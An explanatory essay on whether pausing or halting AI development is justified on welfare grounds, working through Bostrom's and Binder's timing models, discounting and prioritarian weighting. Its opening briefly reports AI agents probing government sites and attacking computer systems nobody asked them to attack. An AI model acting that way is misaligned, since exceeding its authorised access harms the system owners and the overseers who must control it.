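# Halting or pausing AI: what reasoning from total welfare supports

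## What counts as a halt, and how welfare is added up

A halt to artificial intelligence (AI) is any policy that stops people from developing or using AI systems, whether for a few weeks or permanently. Governments and companies weigh such policies on several grounds, including law, national security, public consent and welfare. Judged by total welfare, a halt is worth having if the lives of everyone affected, added together, go better with it than without it. People who reason this way reach opposite answers, often from similar facts about what AI can do and how dangerous it might become.

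The question became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused the training of its most advanced models twice within three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In September, the US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called for a general pause in *Pause AI Development NOW*. The same month, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk backed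 Amodei's call.

People can support slowing AI development without supporting a stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. In a reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then seeking an international deal. Lifland reasoned that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would probably not be enough.

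### Four policies under one word

People who argue about a halt often have different policies in mind, and the policies put different benefits at stake.

A pause on frontier training stops developers from training models more capable than the best they already have. Chatbots, coding assistants and other products on the market keep running. While the pause lasts, people forgo whatever the next generation of models would have given them. Amodei's proposal for pacing falls short of a pause. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Anthropic's first step is to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on that model's successors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared this to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when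 the driver needs to stop the car.

A developer can also finish a system and delay its release, as OpenAI did on 28 September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Thomas Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company wanted to balance that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. During the delay, users go without the new model's improvements over their current one, which may be small. In return, researchers can test the system that will be released, which a pause on training does not allow.

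A lasting ban has no end date. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask for more in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarizes their demand as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty of unlimited duration. He notes that even they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. A lasting ban would hold back every benefit that only far more capable AI could bring, and many people now alive might die before it ended. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's AI tools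 running, but strict limits on computing infrastructure might not.

Withdrawal takes away a system that people already use, so the loss starts at once and falls on identifiable people. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers. The US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, and the company concluded that it could comply only by cutting off everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer who could switch lost only the difference in value between the withdrawn model and the next best one.

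These differences matter when anyone puts a figure on the value of AI. Suppose a survey finds that people would demand a large payment to give up their AI assistant for a year. That payment measures what they would lose if the assistant were withdrawn, but it shouldn't be counted as a loss from a pause, because people would keep their assistants during a pause. The hope of future cures is a strong reason against a lasting ban, a weaker one against a short pause, and hardly a reason at all against withdrawing one particular chatbot.

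### How the sum works

Aggregate welfare is the sum of how well life goes for everyone who counts. Since nobody knows in advance which outcome a policy will bring, analysts compare policies by expected value. For each policy, they list the possible outcomes, value each in a common unit, multiply each value by the outcome's probability, and add the results. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good it is, as the unit. The policy with the highest expected value is the best one.

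An invented case shows the steps. An island has 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 900 are younger people with 40 years left to live and 100 are old people with 2 years left. Engineers have built a medical AI system that will add 10 healthy years to every life if it works and kill everyone at once if it fails. The chance of failure today is 10%. Five more years of testing would cut it to 2%, but the old people would die in the meantime.

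With immediate release, each younger islander has a 90% chance of gaining 10 years and a 10% chance of losing 40, for an average gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 years. Each old islander has less to lose and gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 years on average. The island gains 900 × 5 + 100 × 8.8 = 5,380 years. If the islanders wait five years instead, the younger ones have 35 years left at the time of release, and each can expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 35 = 9.1 extra years. The old gain nothing, so the total is 900 × 9.1 = 8,190 years.

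Immediate release is a clear gain compared with never releasing the system, which serves as the zero point, but a loss of 2,810 years compared with the five-year wait. The verdict on a policy therefore depends on what would happen otherwise, and much of the dispute is about that. If a neighboring island were about to release its own untested version, with the same danger to everybody, the five-year wait would no longer be possible, so its 8,190 years would not be a reason to hold back. Amodei makes the same kind of argument about authoritarian states. Bostrom argues separately that a world without superintelligence is not a safe baseline, because people in it still die of disease and old age and face other dangers.

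### The choices that drive the answer

The island's totals depend on assumptions, the most important of which is whose lives to count. The totals so far include only the present inhabitants. The models in later sections do the same when they apply the person-affecting view, which judges a policy by its effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever is chosen. Because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later births, hardly any future people will exist whatever is chosen, so the models count only people now alive. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of all welfare, including that of people who may or may not come to exist. Bostrom calls a perspective that includes all possible future generations "impersonal".

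Suppose a later generation of 10,000 islanders will each live 70 years without the system and 80 with it, provided the island survives, and that a fifty-year wait would reduce the chance of failure to 0.5%. The present inhabitants would gain nothing from this wait, because all of them would be dead by the end of it. On the total view it is the best choice, even though the facts about the system and its danger are the same. The later generation can expect 0.995 × 100,000 − 0.005 × 700,000 = 96,000 extra years from it, compared with 92,190 for both generations together if the island waits five years and 25,380 if it releases the system at once.

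If some AI systems are moral patients, meaning that their welfare counts for its own sake, then their lives belong in the sum too, and a halt could help or harm them directly. Bostrom sets digital minds aside in his paper, along with other considerations he calls "arcane".

When a benefit arrives may also matter. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than present ones. One reason to use one is that people might die before the benefit arrives, but a model that already includes the chance of dying should not count it twice. The remaining reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about what happens later simply because it is later. At a rate of 3%, a year of life 40 years from now counts for about 31% of a year lived now, and a year a century from now for about 5%. On the island, the younger people's 10 extra years come at the end of their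 lives and shrink to the equivalent of about 2.6, while the 40 years they stand to lose begin today and shrink only to about 23. Immediate release then offers each of them almost no expected gain, because a 90% chance of gaining 2.6 years and a 10% chance of losing 23 both come to about 2.3 years. At a rate of 5%, they expect to lose from immediate release, and the island's total for it falls just below zero.

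Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit of income or life adds less welfare than the one before. A tenth loaf of bread does less good than the first, and many people would say something similar about a thirteenth century of life. Bostrom illustrates this with a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately. The average number of years is the same with or without the bet, yet few people would take it, and some would still refuse if heads came with a bonus. Diminishing marginal utility therefore gives an analyst reason to be more cautious about risking what people already have for a large gain. If the islanders value each year after their next forty half as much as an earlier year, a younger person's expected gain from immediate release falls from 5 years to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 0.5.

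The prioritarian view holds that a given gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. It is easy to confuse with diminishing marginal utility, since both favor giving a hundred-dollar bill to a poor person over a rich one. Bostrom separates them by imagining that the rich person is out of cash and needs a taxi home, so that the bill would do both people equal good. Diminishing marginal utility then gives no reason to prefer either person, but a prioritarian would still give the bill to the poor person, who is worse off overall. On the island, the old are worse off in one sense, because they have only 2 years left and would miss a release delayed by five years. If their gains and losses count five times as much as other people's, the total for immediate release rises to 8,900 and exceeds the total for the five-year wait. Any weight above about 4.2 is enough. An islander who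 thinks the young are worse off, because they have had less life, would give the young more weight.

The table gives the island's totals in extra years of life, with "never release" at zero in every row. Each row after the first changes one assumption and leaves the others the same.

| Assumption | Release now | Wait 5 years | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only present inhabitants count, all years equal | 5,380 | 8,190 | 0 |
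| The later generation counts too | 25,380 | 92,190 | 96,000 |
| 3% discount rate | 740 | 1,970 | 0 |
| Years after the next forty count half | 1,330 | 3,780 | 0 |
| Old people's gains and losses count five times | 8,900 | 8,190 | 0 |

Counting later generations moves the best release date far into the future, while giving priority to the old moves it to the present. Discounting and diminishing marginal utility do not change the ranking of the options in this case, but they cut the value of immediate release by three quarters or more. If the danger were somewhat greater, either could make immediate release worse than never releasing the system.

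### The running example

Later sections apply several published models to one example, to show which assumption changes the answer. The example takes its form from Bostrom's timing model, in which the danger of launching superintelligence declines as safety work advances. In the example, launching today would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, meaning that everyone dies. Each year of delay lowers that chance by a tenth of its current value, so after *t* years it is 20% × 0.9^*t*.

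Each year of delay cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. The risk falls from 20% to 18% after one year, 16.2% after two, 11.8% after five, 7.0% after ten and 2.4% after twenty. It halves about every six and a half years and never reaches zero. Each year also reduces the risk by less than the year before, from two percentage points in the first year to less than one in the tenth. Anyone who favors waiting must therefore keep waiting until they judge that another year's reduction in risk no longer outweighs what is lost by the delay.

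The example specifies only the risk, not what is lost by waiting a year. Each model therefore has to add its own assumptions about how good a successful launch would be, how many people would die of other causes during the wait, and whose lives count. The example also assumes a single launch date, although Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence might arrive through many small steps. Finally, it treats the risk as falling simply because time passes, when in reality it would fall only if researchers learned something useful in that time.

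## The case for delay when all future lives count

Counting every future life gives the strongest welfare-based case for delay, even though it also implies the greatest loss from delay. Bostrom explained why in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper about advanced technology in general. The argument also applies to the running example, in which each year of waiting makes the launch of superintelligence safer.

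### What a year costs and what a percentage point is worth

Bostrom starts from the energy that stars radiate into empty space. A civilization with very advanced technology could settle other star systems and use that energy to support people living good lives, so each year of delay means fewer such lives. To estimate the loss, Bostrom uses the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains about 10^13 stars. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, each second of delay would mean about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) fewer lives. If minds could run on computers, the figure would be about 10^29.

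Bostrom argues that anyone who wants to maximize total welfare should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though delay loses welfare. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can shift the settlement of space by years or decades, so a delay would lose far less of the future than extinction would. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, each equally valuable. In expected value, a 1% chance of losing everything is as bad as the certain loss of 1% of those years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to 10 million years, and more if the future is longer.

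The number of lives lost per second of delay does not affect this comparison. If the galaxies could hold a thousand times as many people, a year's delay would lose a thousand times as many lives, but so would extinction. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10 million years.

Later estimates of the exchange rate are higher. According to *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Earth will remain habitable for roughly another billion years, and descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long. But the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates the loss at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential per year, so a percentage point of risk reduction is worth 50 million years of delay. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion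 site for the effective altruism movement, suggests one part in 10 billion, because the universe is about 10 billion years old. The differences between these estimates hardly matter for any pause that people are likely to attempt.

Bostrom's advice to utilitarians is therefore "Minimize existential risk!" *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that Bostrom directed, gives a weaker version. It recommends maximizing the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb that other moral aims can override.

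The 2003 paper also considers the person-affecting view. Bostrom reasons that if nobody alive today will live to enjoy the settled galaxies, sudden extinction would cut perhaps 40 years from each present life. That would be a huge disaster, but one roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several. Bostrom thought it possible, though, that medical advances would keep some present people alive long enough to share in that future. They would then have so much to gain that reducing existential risk would again be among the highest priorities, but speed would matter as well as safety because the technology would have to arrive before they died. Bostrom planned to analyze both perspectives in the 2026 paper on timing, but left the impersonal one for future work.

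### Why the wait ends

Even if reducing existential risk by a percentage point is worth millions of years of delay, that doesn't imply that humanity should never launch superintelligence, because never launching it could forfeit the same future. The Future of Humanity Institute counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, so the danger that a pause never ends matters greatly on the total view too. Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that a well-behaved superintelligence might help to prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks, and to raise it otherwise.

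In 2021 Binder turned this trade-off into a model with a definite answer. It needs two quantities. The first is *h*, the hazard rate of existential catastrophes other than the launch. The second is *p*(*t*), the chance that a launch after *t* years ends in catastrophe. Humanity survives the wait with probability e^(−*ht*), and the launch then goes well with probability 1 − *p*(*t*). The chance of a good future is the product:

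e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. The best time to launch is when these effects balance, meaning the yearly fall in AI risk equals *h*(1 − *p*). The formula includes 1 − *p* because another catastrophe during the wait destroys a good future only if the launch would have succeeded.

In the running example, the risk falls by a tenth each year, which is a continuous rate of decline of about 10.5%. If *h* is 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century, setting 0.105 × *p* equal to 0.001 × (1 − *p*) gives a remaining risk of about 0.94%. The risk reaches that level after 29 years.

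| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of another catastrophe first | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| 29 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 96.2% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 95.0% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 223 | under 0.1% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

Most of the gain from waiting comes in the first ten years, which add 12 percentage points to the chance of a good future. The last nine of the 29 years add little more than half a point. Waiting too long reduces the gain, though slowly at first. A wait of 50 years is 1.2 points worse than the best choice, and a wait of 223 years is no better than launching today.

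The 29-year figure depends on safety research continuing to reduce the risk. If the risk fell by only a hundredth of its value each year, the best wait would be about 79 years, and the launch would still carry a 9% risk. If the risk did not fall at all, waiting would only prolong exposure to other dangers, and the best choice would be to launch at once, even at a 20% risk. Binder notes that if those other dangers never fade, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so it should launch at some point however dangerous the launch is.

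The choice of *h* matters just as much. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, people who have studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though the institute calls this judgment heavily subjective. Spread evenly, that is 0.1% to 0.22% a year, including the risk from AI, so 0.1% for everything else is not obviously low. A government that feared for its own survival might use a higher figure. At 1% a year, it would wait only about eight years and launch with a risk of nearly 9%. Binder therefore warns that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making a launch safe enough to tempt such a government but still too dangerous for humanity as a whole.

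The danger from AI systems already running during a pause may also belong in *h*. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) builds on Binder's condition and separates "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a stronger model, from "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. In Gan's scenario, which starts from forecasters' judgment that full-speed development carries a 75% risk, a month's pause at the outset removes about fifty times as much danger as it adds, because the first models are still fairly safe. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides, and Gan fits that figure to the forecasters' judgments. The balance could be quite different for a later pause, with more dangerous models in use. If those models added 1% a year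 to the other dangers in the running example, the best wait would fall from 29 years to about seven.

### The activists' calculation

*Pausing AI is positive expected value*, an essay defending the PauseAI movement, makes the argument in dollars. It assumes that superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if humanity delays it to 2100. It values a future in which AI never exceeds human intelligence at zero, success in 2034 at $10^26 (about the combined yearly output of a trillion present-day Earths), and failure at -$10^18 (a trillion future lives lost, at a million dollars each). Success in 2100 is worth 1% less because billions of people would die or suffer in the meantime.

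The early launch then has an expected value of 50% × $10^26, or about $5 × 10^25. The late launch is worth about $7 × 10^25. The loss from failure is too small to affect either total, so the late launch comes out ahead almost entirely because it has a better chance of gaining the $10^26.

A 1% penalty for 66 years of delay is a high estimate, which favors the case for speed. At Ord's rate of one part in five billion a year, the penalty would be several hundred thousand times smaller. Even with the larger penalty, a delay would break even if it raised the chance of success from 50% to about 50.5%.

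One reader objected that the essay's baseline ignores the chance that civilization collapses without superintelligence. The writer doubted that including this chance would change the conclusion, and on the essay's probabilities it would not. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 6% chance of destroying itself in some other way during the 66 years, which lowers the 70% to roughly 66%. The early launch would be the better choice only if that risk were above about 0.5% a year, or 40% a century.

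Some reasonable numbers would make a pause the worse choice, although the writer doubts this. With the same 0.1% annual risk from other dangers, the delay has to raise the chance of success by about four percentage points to offset that risk. The essay assumes a gain of 20 points, but people who expect little useful safety research during a pause could reasonably assume less than four.

### Tiny probabilities and distant years

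Bostrom's reasoning can also justify much stranger conclusions than a pause. The Future of Humanity Institute estimates that the future could hold 10^16 lives even if humanity never leaves Earth. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. (The institute gives a figure a hundred times higher, which does not follow from its numbers.) With larger estimates of the number of future lives, a reduction in risk too small to detect can outweigh saving a billion people for certain. Many people take this as a sign that the method is flawed, since speculation about the far future could override any present good.

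Longtermists give great weight to the distant future. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they assign infinite value to a future in which humanity never dies out and only finite value to any future that ends. Taken literally, this means expected value cannot be used to decide whether to delay AI. If delay raised the chance of an endless future from 80% to 99%, the expected value would be infinite either way.

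Defenders of delay can answer that the running example does not rely on tiny reductions in risk. The first year of waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, which would matter even to people who had never considered settling distant galaxies. Someone who refused to act on any yearly reduction smaller than a tenth of a percentage point would still wait 29 years. The objection does count against much longer waits. If humanity faced no danger except the launch, and the only loss from delay were galaxies drifting out of reach at Ord's rate, the optimal wait under Binder's formula would be about 175 years. The last of those years would reduce the risk by roughly two parts in ten billion, and only an enormous estimate of the future's value could justify waiting for that.

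Pure time discounting weakens the case for delay more. In Binder's formula a yearly discount rate has the same effect as a yearly danger, so an analyst adds it to *h*. A rate of 1% cuts the best wait in the running example from 29 years to about seven. At 3%, the best choice is to launch immediately, with the full 20% risk. The change is larger than on the island because the benefits here begin at launch instead of at the end of each person's life. These figures assume, as Binder does, that life before the launch counts for very little compared with life after it. If it counted for more than about a ninth as much, even someone with a 3% rate would have reason to wait a little.

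The usual reply is that pure time discounting gives later people less weight, and absurdly little over long periods. At 1% a year, one death today would outweigh 10^43 deaths ten thousand years from now. By the same reasoning, people living ten thousand years ago should have sacrificed all of present civilization for a small benefit to themselves.

Some people who accept this still want a small discount rate, because forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. But some long-range predictions are more reliable than others. Nobody can foresee the politics of the year 12,000, but we can safely predict that no humans will be alive then if humanity dies out this century. Analysts can account for less certain outcomes by adjusting their probabilities. Applying a fixed yearly discount means assuming that uncertainty grows at the same rate forever.

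### Whether a good launch secures a good future

The claim that extinction is permanent also answers the broader doubt that anyone alive today can predictably influence the far future. The effects of most actions fade or become hard to predict. Preventing extinction seems different because later generations exist only if it succeeds. But the benefit lasts only as long as humanity also avoids every later catastrophe.

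The philosopher David Thorstad makes this central to his argument against giving existential risk overwhelming priority, as Riley Harris explains in *Summary*. Suppose every century is equally valuable and each carries the same 20% chance of ending everything. The expected future is then worth only four centuries. Eliminating the danger from this century raises that to five, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one. If the danger were 1% a century, the expected future would be worth 99 centuries. So people who think the risks are severe and will stay so have less reason to regard the future as astronomically valuable.

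This argument greatly reduces Bostrom's exchange rate between safety and delay. With a lasting danger of 20% a century, humanity can expect about 450 more years, so one percentage point of risk reduction is worth about four and a half years of waiting instead of 10 million. A substantial delay still makes sense in the running example, where raising *h* to match the 20% gives a best wait of about 21 years and a remaining risk of 2%. Thorstad's argument therefore defeats the claim that safety outweighs almost everything else, but not the case for a pause of a decade or two.

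Defenders of the larger claim need to show that the danger will fall sharply once humanity gets through the present period. Binder builds this into the model by assuming that an aligned superintelligence, one that shares its makers' aims, lets humanity achieve its full potential. Such a system might detect engineered viruses or help to prevent wars. It might also arrive in a world with several rival superintelligences and new weapons. The astronomical figures depend on the first outcome, and no evidence yet settles which is more likely.

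These arguments assume that the future is worth having. It might contain more suffering than happiness, perhaps because settlers take factory farming to other planets or because people create vast numbers of digital minds and mistreat them. If total future welfare is negative, extinction prevents more harm than good, and both of Bostrom's reasons reverse. Reaching the stars sooner would be bad, and so would improving the odds of reaching them at all. Doubt about the future's value does not weaken the argument gradually, because the size of that value cancels out of Binder's formula. Someone who thinks the future is only slightly better than nothing gets the same 29 years as an optimist, but someone who thinks it is slightly worse than nothing has no reason to want a successful launch on any date.

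Part of the reply is that existential risk, as Bostrom and his colleagues define it, includes not only extinction but also futures in which humanity survives and permanently loses most of its potential. Minimizing it therefore also means trying to prevent a lasting dystopia. PauseAI's defender sees a further reason to pause in the possibility that a badly built superintelligence would create suffering on an astronomical scale. Others dispute which futures count as failures, and *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that AI successors could carry on the value even if they replaced humanity. A pessimist could accept the warning about suffering and still reject the rest of the case, since a pause that only prevents extinction does not improve life in the future it preserves. To persuade the pessimist, defenders of delay would have to show that the extra years improve how people use superintelligence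 as well as their odds of surviving its launch.

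## The case for going ahead when only people now alive count

A delay that hardly matters over billions of years could deprive someone alive today of everything superintelligence might give them, because they may die before it arrives. In the 2026 working paper on timing, Bostrom asks when people now alive should want a launch if only their own lives counted. For many of the risk levels he tries, they should want it immediately or within a few years.

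Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up, and can expect to live only several more months. The operation might kill the patient, but if it works it brings many more years in better health. Such a patient could reasonably accept a high risk, or wait a while if a better surgeon were on the way. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a lifetime unless medicine changes radically.

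His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average living person has 40 more years, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

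The 97% figure depends on radical life extension. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The figure also comes from comparing a launch with never launching. As the island example showed, a launch can be better than never launching and still be much worse than waiting.

### The best time to launch

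Bostrom's timing model therefore lets the launch happen after *t* years. It uses four quantities:

- *m*0 is a person's chance of dying per year before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*1 is the same chance after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- *p*0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, which is 20% in the running example.
- *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), or about 0.105 in the running example.

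The best wait, in years, is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*0(*m*0 + *r*) / (*m*0 − *m*1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

The formula comes from comparing what a little more waiting adds with what it takes away. In the running example, each year of delay initially gives each person one year of ordinary life and lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points. Success brings 1,400 years of life, so each point is worth 14 years and the added safety is worth about 29.5 years per person. But 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and each of them loses an 80% chance of 1,400 years, an average loss of 28 years across everyone. Waiting gains 30.5 years and loses 28, so it is worth starting to wait.

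As the risk falls, further waiting removes less of it, and people who die before the launch miss one that was more likely to succeed. The gain and the loss from waiting become equal when the risk falls to (*m*0 − *m*1)/(*m*0 + *r*), which is 18.6% here. That takes about eight months.

If the starting risk is 50%, it is still best to launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, but that takes about nine years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by only 2% a year, it is best to launch at once, since each year of waiting would add less than 7 years per person and take away 28. Launching at once is best whenever the risk falls by less than about 9% a year, so waiting is only barely justified in the running example.

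| Wait | Risk at launch | Present people who die first | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 0% | 1,120 |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 2% | 1,121 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 12% | 1,094 |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 22% | 1,023 |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 39% | 844 |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 52% | 692 |

For people now alive, the best wait adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and even a five-year wait shortens it by only about 2%. Waiting 29 years, the best choice on the total view, would reduce their life expectancy by more than a third, and over half of them would die before the launch. Binder's model and Bostrom's have almost the same structure. The main difference is that waiting exposes humanity to a 0.1% yearly chance of another catastrophe in Binder's model, while in Bostrom's it exposes each person to a 2.5% yearly chance of death.

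The model sets the level of risk at which to launch rather than the length of the wait. People who repeated the calculation next year with the same death rate would still get a threshold of 18.6%, and by then they would be closer to it. This answers a reader of the paper who worried that the launch would never come if the calculation always came out in favor of waiting a few more years.

Faster safety progress can lengthen the best wait. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait rises from nothing at 1% progress a year to 2.6 years at 50%, then falls to under ten months at 99%. Waiting is hardly worthwhile here when progress is slow, and a short wait removes most of the risk when progress is very fast. Waits of several decades are best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. For example, a 99% risk that falls by a thousandth of its value each year justifies waiting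 58 years.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Discounting shortened the wait on the total view, because Binder assumes that life before the launch counts for very little. In Bostrom's plain model, it lengthens the wait. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch shrink to the equivalent of about 33, while the 40 years that people already expect shrink only to about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice what people risk losing, instead of 35 times as much. The best wait in the running example rises from eight months to 2.6 years. This fairly ordinary discount rate also removes the paper's most startling result, because the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

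If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait in the running example falls to zero, because people who discount the future are impatient for the better life to begin. But improving that life further has a limited effect, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3% discount rate and the risk falling by a tenth each year, no improvement in the quality of life would justify launching at once if the risk were above about 34%.

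Bostrom then adds diminishing marginal utility. Drawing on studies of how people value length of life, he raises each person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, so doubling the total multiplies its value by about 1.7. The adjustment brings the best wait in the running example back up to 1.1 years.

This adds a modest amount of caution. Without discounting, someone with 40 years left and these preferences would accept Bostrom's coin flip between death and a longer life only if heads brought at least 103 more years, rather than 80. Many people would refuse even that. The most cautious version Bostrom tries, with a power of 0.65, raises the wait to 1.9 years.

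| Assumptions | Best wait, 20% starting risk | Best wait, 50% starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Discounting, better life and diminishing marginal utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The starting risk changes the answer far more than any of these refinements. People who put that risk at 50% should want to wait most of a decade or longer under every set of assumptions in the table, even if they care only about people now alive.

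### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom next drops the assumptions that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety work always proceeds at the same pace. He divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody has built the system that developers will eventually launch, so safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. He supposes that the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year during this phase. In the second, the system exists but its developers hold it back, and researchers can examine it directly and use its abilities in their work.

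He expects this to bring rapid progress that soon slows. In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months of the second phase, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that. The risk therefore falls by 30% in the first 3.6 months and by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

Suppose the system is five years away, a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and that risk falls by a tenth each year until the system exists. If the calculation includes discounting, better lives and diminishing marginal utility, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months once the system is ready. The launch then comes after 5.3 years, with a risk of about 8%. If developers could build the system as quickly as they liked, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch four years earlier, with a risk of about 10.5%.

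Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then be ready to pause before using it fully. In the example, hurrying adds more than two percentage points to the risk of extinction. It is still the better choice in the model because fewer people die while waiting and the better life begins sooner. Bostrom chose the rates of progress to illustrate the idea, and the advice to hurry depends on them. If the burst of progress depends on years of earlier work on weaker systems, skipping those years would make it smaller.

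The pause also gives researchers time to find out how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, the decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

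When developers can test the system, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In Bostrom's scenario with a system five years away and progress of 10% a year, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where the system already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can launch early after a run of passes, but the average risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing improves the outcome in both scenarios by the model's measure, but only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a test fails.

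### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date for the average person is not the best for everyone. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula, applied to one person, implies that someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch at any risk up to about 48%. In the running example, someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. People in poor health are in a similar position to the old. Poor people may have less to lose, because their lives now are harder and they would gain the same benefits if the launch went well.

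Bostrom concludes that the prioritarian view favors an earlier launch because these groups are worse off. He argues that poor people have fewer years left on average even though poor countries have younger populations, so their youth doesn't give them more reason to wait. The difference in life expectancy between the richest and poorest countries, which can exceed 25 years at birth, is much smaller when measured in years remaining, but it doesn't reverse.

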